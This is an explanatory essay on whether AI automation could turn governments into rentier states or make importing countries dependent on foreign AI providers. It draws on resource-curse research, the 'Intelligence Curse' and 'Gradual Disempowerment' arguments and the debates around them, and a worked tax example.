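# Does AI automation turn national economies into rentier dependents of foreign model providers?

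## What is a rentier state, and how would a country come to depend on foreign AI providers?

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay, such as oil income, and little from taxing its own people. Political economists developed the idea to describe the oil exporters of the Middle East, whose governments came to spend large sums that did not come from their citizens' work or taxes. Some writers now expect artificial intelligence to produce something similar elsewhere, although the comparison has an obvious weakness, since a country that imports AI pays rent to foreigners instead of receiving it. When firms in a country replace workers with AI services from abroad, part of what they used to pay in wages leaves the country as fees, and the government collects less tax on wages. The worry is that such a government might come to resemble an oil monarchy that can do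 without its citizens.

Rent, in the economic sense, is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource or service in supply, usually earned because few others can offer it. Suppose a barrel of oil costs 20 dollars to produce, including a normal return on the investment, and sells for 70. The other 50 dollars are rent, because the owner would have kept pumping for 20. AI providers, the companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Alibaba, can also earn rent. Their rent is the revenue left after they pay for chips, electricity and researchers and give investors a normal return. A provider that only just covers those costs earns no rent, however much it sells abroad, so the rent that leaves a country is not the same as the total fees it pays to foreign providers.

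The definition of a rentier state still in use comes largely from the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987). In such a state, rents predominate in the economy, which Beblawi admitted is a matter of judgement, and they come from abroad. Only a few people help generate the rents, while everyone else distributes or spends them, and the government is the main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition easily because oil brought in more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and employed only 2 or 3 per cent of their workers. A recent Belfer Center account of the region defines rents in nearly the same way, as income that comes from outside, takes little work and goes mainly to the government.

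Beblawi insisted that a rentier state's rent must come from abroad. When landlords live off farmers in their own country, the rent only redistributes income within a productive economy, because someone at home still has to grow the crop. Rent from abroad can sustain a country that produces little. But foreign income alone does not make a country a rentier state by his definition, which excludes a country that lives on tourism if most of its people work for that income.

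Lenin had earlier used "rentier state" in a different sense in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, written in 1916. He meant the rich creditor countries, above all Britain, whose investors lived on interest and dividends from overseas. By his figures, that income was five times what Britain earned from its foreign trade. Lenin's rentiers were private investors, whereas Beblawi's chief rentier was a government. At first sight, a country that is home to large AI companies looks more like Lenin's Britain than Beblawi's Kuwait.

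People worry about rentier states because of the resource curse, the claim that natural resource wealth tends to harm a country's politics or growth. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces the term in print to the geographer Richard Auty in 1993 and reports that petroleum is the only resource consistently associated with less democracy and worse institutions. The evidence on growth is mixed. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, contrasts Nigeria with Botswana. Nigeria's oil revenue per head rose about tenfold between 1965 and 2000, but its income per head did not grow. Botswana drew 40 per cent of its GDP from diamonds and grew faster than any other country. The forecast about AI relies on the political version of the claim, which is that a government with enough windfall revenue (public money that citizens did not pay in tax, such as oil income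 or foreign aid) may have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Dependency theory addresses the countries on the paying side. It is a family of theories which hold that poorer economies are shaped and limited by their ties to richer ones, which control technology, capital and markets. Dos Santos (1970), in *The Structure of Dependence*, called a country dependent when its economy can grow only as a reflection of another's growth, and he allowed that the immediate effect could be good or bad. The newest form of dependence he saw was technological. Latin American manufacturers needed machines that foreign companies had patented, so they either paid royalties or let the companies in as investors. An employer who pays a monthly fee for a foreign AI model is in much the same position.

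A provider's home state is the country where it is based and whose laws bind it. An importing country is one whose firms, households and government buy most of their AI services from foreign providers. Its government may lose state autonomy. The sociologist Theda Skocpol defines autonomy as a state's ability to form goals that do not simply reflect the demands of social groups or classes, and she treats the capacity to carry out those goals separately. With foreign AI, autonomy and capacity are hard to separate, and the opposition comes from outside the country, so state autonomy here means a government's ability to choose and carry out policies that foreign companies or their home states oppose.

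### One job at two prices

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates for a real country. An office worker costs an employer 50,000 a year. According to the OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026*, taxes on a single worker with an average wage averaged 35.1 per cent of labour costs across 38 mostly rich countries in 2025. This counts income tax and employer and employee social contributions, minus cash benefits. At 35 per cent, the treasury gets 17,500 and the worker takes home 32,500.

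Now the employer dismisses the worker and buys a foreign AI service that does the same job for 10,000, which goes abroad. The remaining 40,000 stays in the country, and who gets it depends on competition. If the employer's rivals are slow to follow, the employer keeps it as profit. If they buy the same service, the firms undercut one another and the 40,000 goes to customers through lower prices.

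The treasury loses the 17,500 in either case. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, a profit tax of 25 per cent (an assumed rate) brings back 10,000, leaving the treasury 7,500 short. If prices fall instead, there is no extra profit to tax, and the treasury recovers only whatever sales tax customers pay when they spend their savings. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* describes a worse scenario for the United States, in which very capable AI sells at close to its running cost, AI-made goods and services with almost no margin drive out many existing firms, and corporate tax receipts fall as well.

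If the service instead costs 40,000, the employer still saves money and dismisses the worker, but four fifths of the old labour cost now leaves the country.

| Per job, per year | Service at 10,000 | Service at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that goes abroad | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Saving that stays in the country | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss of taxes on the wage | 17,500 | 17,500 |
| Extra profit tax if the firm keeps the saving | 10,000 | 2,500 |
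| Treasury's net loss if the firm keeps the saving | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Treasury's net loss if prices fall instead | 17,500 | 17,500 |

Only part of this loss comes from the AI being foreign. If the service were free, the firm would keep 50,000 and pay 12,500 in profit tax, and the treasury would still be 5,000 short. That shortfall arises because the country taxes profit more lightly than work, and it would be the same with AI from a domestic company. Paying a foreign provider adds a loss of a quarter of the fee, which is the profit tax the country would have collected had the money stayed. This comes to 2,500 for the cheap service and 10,000 for the expensive one.

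Most writing on AI and public revenue is about the domestic part of the problem. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues describe the shift from wages to profits as a move from a higher-taxed base to a lower-taxed one, and RAND estimates that American corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. The shift matters because governments rely heavily on taxing work. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts income taxes and social contributions at more than half of revenue in most developed countries, and corporate taxes at about 12 per cent. The example leaves out the further tax that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains, which would return some money to the treasury, though Windfall Trust notes that the rates are often preferential and that owners can defer payment indefinitely.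 It also leaves out unemployment benefit and the lost sales tax on what the worker used to buy, both of which would leave the treasury worse off.

The example's bigger omission is what the worker does next. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that most displaced workers will move into new occupations and industries, as they did in earlier waves of technological change, and that governments should therefore leave the tax base alone. If that is right, the losses in the example would last only a year or two. Because the old job still gets done, the country as a whole comes out ahead once the worker finds a new job worth more than the fee, which is 10,000 for the cheap service and 40,000 for the expensive one. Replacing the lost tax revenue takes a better-paid job. Even if the firm keeps the saving as taxable profit, the new job,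 taxed at the same 35 per cent, has to cost its employer about 21,400 with the cheap service or 42,900 with the expensive one.

Those thresholds look easy to reach when AI is cheap and hard to reach when it is expensive. They also depend on there being a new job that AI cannot do for less. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study the case where no such job exists because machines can perform virtually all economically valuable work. They expect the two main modern tax bases, labour income and human consumption, to erode gradually. The earlier waves of automation that ITIF cites are reasonable evidence about tools that replaced only some tasks, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could also do the worker's next job.

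The worker's cost sets a ceiling on the fee, since no employer would pay more than 50,000 for the same work. The provider's own cost sets a floor. Where the fee settles between the two depends on competition among providers. If supplying the service costs the provider 9,000 a year, including a normal return, then a fee of 10,000 contains 1,000 of rent and a fee of 40,000 contains 31,000. In RAND's scenario, the fee settles near the floor. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, thinks it is more likely to drift upward, because the owner's pricing power grows as the technology becomes essential and the market concentrates.

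A country can become dependent this way without anyone choosing it. Thousands of employers each make a sensible decision to replace workers with AI when the fee is 10,000. If the fee later rises to 40,000, paying it is still cheaper for each of them than rehiring, and by then the people who could do the job may have gone elsewhere.

### Receiving rent and paying it

Paying fees abroad also affects the rest of the economy differently from receiving oil money. Dutch disease is the damage that a large inflow of foreign currency does to a country's other exporters. As people spend the money at home, the real exchange rate rises and the country's other goods become too expensive for foreign buyers. The name comes from the Netherlands, where gas discoveries in the 1960s strengthened the guilder and made other exports less competitive (Ebrahimzadeh 2017, *Dutch Disease*).

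Van der Ploeg cites estimates for 135 countries in which other exports fall by 35 to 70 cents for each dollar of resource windfall. Paying for foreign AI has the opposite effect, because firms sell their own currency to buy the provider's, which weakens their currency and makes the country's exports cheaper. Lane and Milesi-Ferretti (2000) found in *The Transfer Problem Revisited* that countries with net debts to the rest of the world, which have to make payments abroad, tend to have weaker real exchange rates. They measured debts and investments, not software fees, so applying the finding to AI is an inference, though the mechanism is the same. The harm to the importing country is that its money buys less abroad, including less AI. One exception is a country where a foreign company operates oil fields, mines, factories or data centres. Ebrahimzadeh counts foreign direct investment among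 the inflows that can cause Dutch disease, so a data-centre boom might cause it in a small economy, at least during construction.

Whether this produces a rentier state depends on which government gets the money. Wossnig models a country that owns the AI, such as the United States, and one that pays for it, such as the United Kingdom, and concludes that they need almost opposite policies. Importing countries also differ in whether they manage to tax the foreign provider.

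A country that can tax its own AI providers may be in a rentier position. Foreign customers pay the rent and few people work to produce it, as with oil. But the rent goes first to shareholders, and the government becomes the main recipient only if it taxes them heavily. So far, the American government raises much more from taxing work than from taxing companies. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate for 2026 of $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes from all industries.

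An importing state that succeeds in taxing foreign providers is also in a rentier position, though a less secure one. Its government collects from a few foreign companies instead of from its voters, but the money originally comes from its own firms' payments to those companies. If the provider raises its price to cover the tax, those firms bear it, and the levy works like an ordinary sales tax. Only the part that comes out of the provider's rent is a true windfall. In the example, recovering the 15,000 loss on the expensive service would take a tax of 37.5 per cent of the fee, which the provider could pay out of its 31,000 of rent. Recovering 7,500 on the cheap service would take 75 per cent of the fee, but the provider earns only 1,000 of rent. A government could therefore live on foreign AI companies only where AI sells for far more than it costs to supply, and only with a tax that captures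 the payments for it. Wossnig finds that corporate, robot and computing taxes largely miss these payments.

A state that imports AI without taxing the foreign providers pays rent instead of receiving it, so it is not a rentier state by Beblawi's definition. It loses taxes on wages, as in the forecast, but receives no outside money to replace them, so it has to tax the wages, profits and spending that remain at home. It may still lose autonomy if its hospitals and ministries come to depend on a service that a foreign company can reprice, or that a foreign government can order the company to switch off. The state would then be dependent in something like Dos Santos's sense, while relying on its own taxpayers as much as before.

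## Why do some writers expect AI to do to states what oil did?

The best-known version of this forecast is *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025 (Drago and Laine, 2025). It argues that AI will come to do most of the work that people are now paid to do. Governments and companies would then earn their money from AI instead of people, so they would lose the incentive to educate, employ or support them. People who neither work nor pay much tax would have little to bargain with, so they would lose political influence too. The name plays on the resource curse, and the essays treat oil states as societies where wealth has already stopped depending on citizens' work.

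A few months earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues had made a broader argument about economies, cultures and states in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because no government has ever been able to function without its people's work, taxes and obedience. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present. They too use the rentier state as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its people.

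### How much work would AI have to replace?

Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that outperforms junior staff for 10,000 dollars a year, at least 80 per cent less than an employee costs. In their scenario, most firms dismiss nobody at first but hire fewer juniors. As the systems improve, firms cut more senior jobs, and managers use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs. Eventually a few boards replace even the executives, a stage Drago and Laine call their most speculative. They say factors such as regulation, unions, sceptical managers and trades that depend on prestige or personal contact could slow the process. They expect AI to replace manual workers later, once robots are good enough.

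Part of their evidence was that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR, the evaluator that measured this trend, has since reported faster doubling, so the technical half of this step looks stronger than when they wrote it. The trend is weaker evidence about employment, which also depends on those obstacles and on whether displaced workers find other jobs.

One objection is that the forecast needs nearly complete automation. According to Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. It uses these figures to warn that the curse is taking hold when a rich country's revenue starts to look like an oil state's. Suppose that taxes on work supply half of a government's revenue, and that company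 taxes exactly replace whatever automation takes away. The government would have to lose more than a third of its taxes on work to depend on companies as much as Norway depends on oil. Even losing all of them would not bring it to the Saudi level, since company taxes would then supply only 61.5 per cent of revenue. Partial automation could therefore produce Norway's degree of dependence, but *The Intelligence Curse* holds up Norway as having escaped the curse.

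On LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, a critic of *The Intelligence Curse* found its scenario implausible. The critic argued that an AI that could do every job could also do the jobs in companies capable of making weapons, so it would be dangerous long before unemployment became the main worry. The authors replied that they do not assume progress stops at that point, and that the jobs do not come back if AI gets smarter still. They conceded that if misaligned AI kills everyone in 2027, the economic problem never arrives. Their reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but the forecast still depends on AI replacing most work.

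### Which government gets the money?

Drago and Laine compare advanced AI to oil because it takes immense capital to develop, few will control it, and whoever lives on the income will not need people for revenue. They expect control to rest with the AI companies, the states where those companies are based, and the suppliers of chips, robots, raw materials and electricity. The government that comes to resemble an oil monarchy is therefore that of a state where AI companies are based. They also note that rentier states sell their resource to foreign buyers, and a country that imports AI is one of the buyers. Japan and Germany have imported oil for decades without becoming rentier states. The parallel is imperfect because imported AI might do workers' jobs, which imported oil did not.

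The essays address importing countries only indirectly, in a short passage on inequality between states. Some countries will gain far more from AI than others, and a government that pays its citizens a basic income would find it hard to extend the payments to foreigners. Emigration would offer less of a way out, because countries admit immigrants mainly for their work. The feared result is something like "a global caste system based on country of birth". This poverty and exclusion could occur without any government in the poorer countries becoming independent of its citizens.

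The warning sign also misleads in an importing country. Suppose a government has revenue of 100, of which 50 comes from taxes on work and 11.5 from taxes on companies. If the taxes on work halve and nothing replaces them, revenue falls to 75 and the companies' share rises to about 15 per cent. By this measure the country looks more like Norway, even though its government has lost a quarter of its revenue and gained no new income.

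Kulveit and colleagues likewise write of states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, but say little about where those profits arise. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, come closer to addressing this. They first predict that states will raise most of their revenue by taxing AI capital and will therefore stop attending to citizens. They then argue for new taxes on AI where people use it, warning that otherwise all but the few countries with their own providers and chips will fall behind. Without such taxes, most governments could not raise most of their revenue from AI, as the first prediction requires.

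### Do governments that live on rent neglect their people?

If a government does collect the money, the forecast depends on how the government spends it. Drago and Laine argue that states build schools, roads and honest courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, they say, but the state will have no reason to fund the school. This is their answer to the common reply that some jobs will always need a human. In their account, an oil government invests just enough to extract the oil and get it to port.

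Irwin and colleagues describe the consequences more strongly, saying that most citizens of the rentier states they name, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, "live in abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The United Nations commission for Western Asia, ESCWA, estimated that 13.6 per cent of Saudi nationals were poor in 2021, down from 18.2 per cent in 2010, and that about one in ten Omani nationals were poor. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates the rate was below 2 per cent.

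These figures also include people who are not destitute. OGN News, a trade publication, reported that ESCWA's poverty lines ranged from about $4.60 to $14.70 a day per person. The Saudi line was 5,394 riyals a month for a household, or roughly $1,440. The lowest line is about twice the $2.15 a day that the World Bank used for extreme poverty in the Congo figures that Drago and Laine quote. Analysts questioned the estimates partly because Gulf citizens also receive state benefits, which would further weaken the case for mass destitution. That case is stronger for Venezuela, whose economy collapsed in the 2010s.

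Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource rents of just over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and both had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil would rather keep the money, but spend it on welfare when they fear a revolt.

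This is a serious problem for the claim that governments stop investing in people once they no longer need their taxes, because fear of revolt can also give rulers a reason to invest. Drago and Laine have three answers: the incentive to neglect people remains, a ruler who has bought off the public can go back to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. The first two are less worrying than they sound, since Oman's arrangement lasted four decades. The third is much stronger, because if rulers spend on welfare out of fear of revolt, they lose that reason to spend once technology removes the fear.

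The essays' other pair of countries is less useful. Drago and Laine present the Democratic Republic of Congo as a victim of the resource curse and Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, as the exception. A LessWrong commenter rightly objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the contrast to show what institutions do. The essays' own figures reinforce the objection. They put mining at about a third of the Congolese state's revenue, close to oil's share in Norway, so the revenue share by itself predicts very little about how a country turns out. The essays also cite 24 trillion dollars of untapped Congolese minerals, but unmined minerals provide no government revenue.

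In reply, the authors asked the commenter for a better explanation of the resource curse and quoted scholars who trace it to the source of a state's revenue. One of them, the sociologist Miguel Centeno, writes that nineteenth-century Peru earned so much from exporting guano, the bird droppings farmers used as fertiliser, that it abolished an unpopular tax in 1855, borrowed heavily and never modernised its tax system. In Chile, nitrate and iodine supplied half of state revenue by 1900 and let the government expand without confronting inequality.

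These are better evidence than Norway and Congo because they follow a single state as its income changes. But they show governments with a new source of money, and a country that imports AI has no such source. The political scientist Terry Karl, also quoted in the paper, argues that states with the same source of revenue come to resemble each other unless "significant state building" came before the export boom. Most rich countries that now import AI built their tax offices and courts long ago, so Karl's exception would apply to them even if they found a way to collect AI rent.

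### What could citizens still bargain with?

Citizens would not lose the vote just because they lost their value as taxpayers. A pensioner who pays little tax has the same vote as a surgeon, and a court keeps its jurisdiction when the treasury's sources of income change. Drago and Laine recognise this. They say the powerful care about ordinary people both because people bring in money and because people can remove them from power, by voting or by credible threats. In *The Intelligence Curse* they grant that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but they think economic incentives outweigh it in the long run because states compete.

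They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states must adopt whatever structure lets them keep up with their rivals. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small warrior elite dominated the battlefield and power became centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread out again. By the same logic, a country that taxes its AI companies to support people who produce nothing could fall behind one that does not. The argument has some force for great powers racing to build AI. It applies less directly to countries outside that race that buy AI from abroad, though they still compete for investment.

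Another LessWrong critic thought that *The Intelligence Curse* put too much weight on slow economic pressures, and that people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. In the discussion, the authors gave three reasons why the economic pressures might act quickly. Competition selects faster when technology changes faster. Its effects can appear suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars forced states to reorganise. And leaders who see where things are heading can act before competition forces them to. The critic answered that all of this speeds up coups and propaganda at least as much. The authors' best point was that coups and lobbying become easier once citizens have lost their economic role. On that view, economic pressures make the other dangers worse, so the two arguments are compatible.

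Kulveit and colleagues explain how elections could survive but matter less as AI replaces citizens as the state's source of taxes, security and legal work. As AI produces more of the economy's output, more tax revenue comes from AI profits, and the government gains less from having skilled and productive citizens. AI could also replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and it could detect protests before they grow. It could draft and interpret laws and eventually help decide cases, which leaves less room for human discretion and may produce rules that people cannot follow without an AI of their own. Politicians might still win elections and nominally make the decisions, while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

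Supporters of the paper disagree about how much of this depends on tax. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses its conclusion but does not think the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark that 47 per cent of Americans pay no income tax; those people still vote. He thinks people have influence because the system needs them to work and because they can rebel. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* offers a similar history, in which industrialisation gathered workers in cities where they could organise and strike, while states came to depend on mass taxation and on citizens' willingness to fight. It adds that no single theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted.

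If Mowshowitz is right, the provider's location matters less than the tax argument implies. A clerk replaced by an AI service cannot strike, whether the provider is domestic or foreign. Citizens of an importing country could then lose influence even if their government never receives a windfall. Oil states are a poor guide to that possibility, because oil chiefly changed their governments' income.

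In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has written on AI-enabled coups, finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated. He thinks a convincing version requires either AI systems that do not do what their owners want or a small group that concentrates power in its own hands. Otherwise, he argues, people could live on investments managed by AI or on state payments funded by taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that redistribution solves the economic problem by making everyone more dependent on the government's goodwill, because the state gains economic leverage over people who live on its payments.

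David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, described what that might look like in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. If a basic income is people's only income, the way to get ahead is to persuade the government to give their group more, and many citizens become something like full-time activists. This constant activism, though aimed at claiming money from the state, is in tension with the paper's own account of rentier states, in which people who pay no tax take less part in politics. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to Drago and Laine, proposes to strengthen citizens' position with assemblies chosen by lot, though an assembly would need some leverage over the government for its decisions to have any effect.

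An importing country that cannot tax foreign providers would have less to hand out than Duvenaud's state, and the taxpayers who funded its basic income could still object to how the government used their money. The security argument also changes. A government that replaces its police and soldiers with a foreign company's AI no longer depends on their willingness to fire on a crowd, but the company or its home state could switch the system off.

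## Do governments that live on oil answer less to their citizens?

The political predictions in these forecasts come from research on oil states, which largely began with a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Most of the essay was about economic development, but as Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy ended by observing that a government with enough oil income can grow without taxing its people. This makes it independent of them, and it also has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers condensed this to "no representation without taxation". One of them, Giacomo Luciani, distinguished production states, which live by taxing their own economies, from allocation states, which mainly hand out income from abroad.

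### How oil money could free a government from its citizens

Beblawi described how Gulf governments handed out oil money. They used their budgets to commit to spending while collecting almost no taxes, and he thought that citizens who paid so little were "far less demanding" about taking part in politics. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from leading families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates copied the scheme within a decade or two. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. The law also required foreign companies to sell through local agents, so merchants could live on a share of those companies' business. When Kuwait allotted shares in new companies to every citizen, people who did not want theirs sold the right to buy them. In such a system people get ahead by being citizens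 and staying in favour, and they have few taxes to question.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, separated the ways oil might keep a country authoritarian. One is through low taxes, since on a common reading of English and French history, people began to demand representation when kings tried to raise taxes. Ross cites some similar cases from the Middle East. Oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchant class, and in Jordan the pressure for representation grew after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. The political scientist John Waterbury was unconvinced, arguing that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts that did not turn into demands for democracy. National histories like these are hard to interpret, and experiments on individual taxpayers test the link between taxation and demands for accountability more directly.

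Oil money also pays for patronage. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule. A government can also use the money to keep people from organising on their own, though scholars disagree about how deliberate this has been. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and created others that served the state. Ruth First, writing about Libya, saw no consistent policy of holding back local business owners. Finally, oil money pays for soldiers. In the Republic of Congo, the government used a boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard.

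Oil income does not guarantee that a ruler will survive. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on the military and still fell in 1979. Skocpol argued that oil had allowed him to rule without an alliance with any independent social class, which made his position more fragile than it looked.

These arguments all apply to governments that receive the oil money, but Ross also considered one that doesn't depend on who receives it. According to modernisation theory, economic growth tends to bring democracy because it gives people education and specialised jobs, and workers with specialised skills can bargain with elites. Oil can make a country rich without creating many such workers. Of the arguments about oil, this one is closest to the case of a country that loses specialised jobs to foreign AI, but the evidence for it is thin. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013),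 a statistical summary of earlier research, found that oil does not seem to hold back democracy through income or urbanisation, though it may do so by harming education.

### Is there a link between oil and dictatorship?

Nearly every oil-rich government in the Middle East has been authoritarian since independence, so the region alone cannot show whether oil is to blame. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted how democratic a country was five years later. After allowing for each country's income, the size of its Muslim population, whether it belonged to the OECD, and how democratic it had been at the start, he found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

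The result was weaker than it looked. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he added country fixed effects. These in effect compare each country only with itself at other times, so permanent features such as its colonial history cannot account for the result. The measure of oil was also poor, because a high export figure may partly indicate poverty. Ross explained in his 2015 review that poor countries export more of their oil because they cannot afford to use it at home. The United States, for example, produced more oil per head than Nigeria but consumed all of it.

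Later researchers used better measures, such as the value of production per head, and most still found less democracy where there was more oil. Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found an overall negative association that was too large to dismiss, though it varied a good deal between regions and between countries with different institutions. But Lall, in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, pointed out that 27 of the 29 studies had mainly handled missing data by dropping the whole observation, a flaw that combining them does not remove. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so the studies included too few of the countries they were trying to explain.

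The evidence is against another possible explanation for the link, that bad governments pump more oil. Oil companies tend to avoid undemocratic and violent countries, and Ross reports that rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries. If politics drove production and oil had no effect on politics, democracies would produce more of the oil.

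The mechanism is harder to identify. Ross found some statistical evidence that governments use oil money to cut taxes and buy support, but he calls the correlations somewhat fragile. Governments hide or misreport their oil income, so researchers often lack the figure they most need. A rival explanation is that control of the government is worth more when it includes control of the oil, so rulers will spend more to keep it. Both explanations predict longer dictatorships and depend on the oil money reaching the state.

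### Why did the effect appear only after about 1980?

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published an influential attack on this idea. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with its own past. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found only eight where more resource wealth went with less democracy. In 19 it went with more democracy, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. They also found no sign that resource wealth reduced democracy in a larger analysis of 163 countries that used country fixed effects. If anything, oil income went with slightly more democracy.

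Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Haber and Menaldo had no control group when they looked at the 53 countries. Oil states did become more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, so the oil states might have democratized faster without oil.

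Andersen and Ross also objected to treating oil as unchanged over two centuries. No country produced a barrel between 1800 and 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced as much as $100 worth per head, in 2007 dollars. Most years in the data are therefore uninformative about oil. They focused on the period after 1940, split it at 1980, and calculated how likely a country was to become democratic in any one year.

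| Annual chance of a transition to democracy | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil income up to $100 per head | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Oil income above $100 per head | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Oil income up to $500 per head | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Oil income above $500 per head | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Up to 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether a dictatorship became a democracy. After that, dictatorships below the $100 line became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. If the later rates held for 20 years, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have about a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy, and an oil-producing one about 27 per cent.

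Most of this gap opened because the rate in other countries more than doubled, while the rate for oil producers as a group barely changed. It fell sharply only among the biggest producers. Oil seems to have helped the typical producer's government avoid the democratisation that spread through much of the authoritarian world in the 1980s and 1990s, rather than making it more authoritarian than before.

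Andersen and Ross think the difference lies in who got the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Dictators with this new income could resist pressures that brought down dictators elsewhere.

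This explanation fits the timing, but Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove it. They lacked reliable data on when each country nationalised its oil, so they could not check whether governments became more secure after taking control. Oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79, so governments were taking a larger share of a much larger sum. Nationalisation and the price rises came too close together for a break around 1980 to show which mattered more.

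Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal compared five oil and gas producers that had been part of the Soviet Union, so their evidence about control does not rely on the 1970s. They concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Where private and foreign investors had a bigger role, tax and budget institutions were likely to be stronger. These findings suggest that ownership matters as well as price, though they come from only five countries and are more about the quality of institutions than about democracy.

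The 1970s break looks solid. Lall reanalysed seven studies that had reached conflicting results. He filled each gap in their data with several plausible values based on the rest of the data, rather than leaving out incomplete observations, then analysed each completed version and combined the results. The results now largely agreed that there has been a political resource curse since the nationalisations of the 1970s but was none before. This supported the break that Ross and Andersen had found, though not Ross's original finding from 2001. Lall's check is useful because Ross is one of the main participants in the debate he reviewed. Joseph Wright and colleagues also found that oil deterred transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979.

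The size of the effect is less certain. In one version of Andersen and Ross's model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3 per cent of the variation in scores among oil producers after 1984. They think such models understate the effect on dictatorships, because the models average it with the effect on democracies, where oil may have no effect. Even so, factors other than oil mostly determine whether a country becomes democratic.

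A brief oil windfall probably has little effect on democracy. Studies of year-to-year changes in oil income find no consistent effect, whereas studies of sustained high income usually find one. Ross suggests that a ruler may need several years of high revenue to set up lasting ways to distribute it, or to save enough to survive a downturn. Some argue that oil also makes countries richer, which may help democracy and offset some of the harm. Attempts to measure this have given different answers, partly because it is unclear how much richer oil has made a country like Nigeria.

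### What happens when the oil runs down?

If oil income makes governments answer less to their citizens, they should become more accountable when they lose it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this in 36 countries where oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They tracked each country's score on an electoral democracy index from ten years before the peak to 20 years after it, and compared it with the general trend among the 36.

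Before the peak, the scores followed that trend. Afterwards they began to rise, and 15 years later they were about 9 points above the trend on a 100-point scale. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic. The gain was about 13 points in the 22 countries that peaked after 1980. It was about 8 points and not statistically significant in the 14 that peaked earlier, roughly as expected if governments had not yet captured most of the rent.

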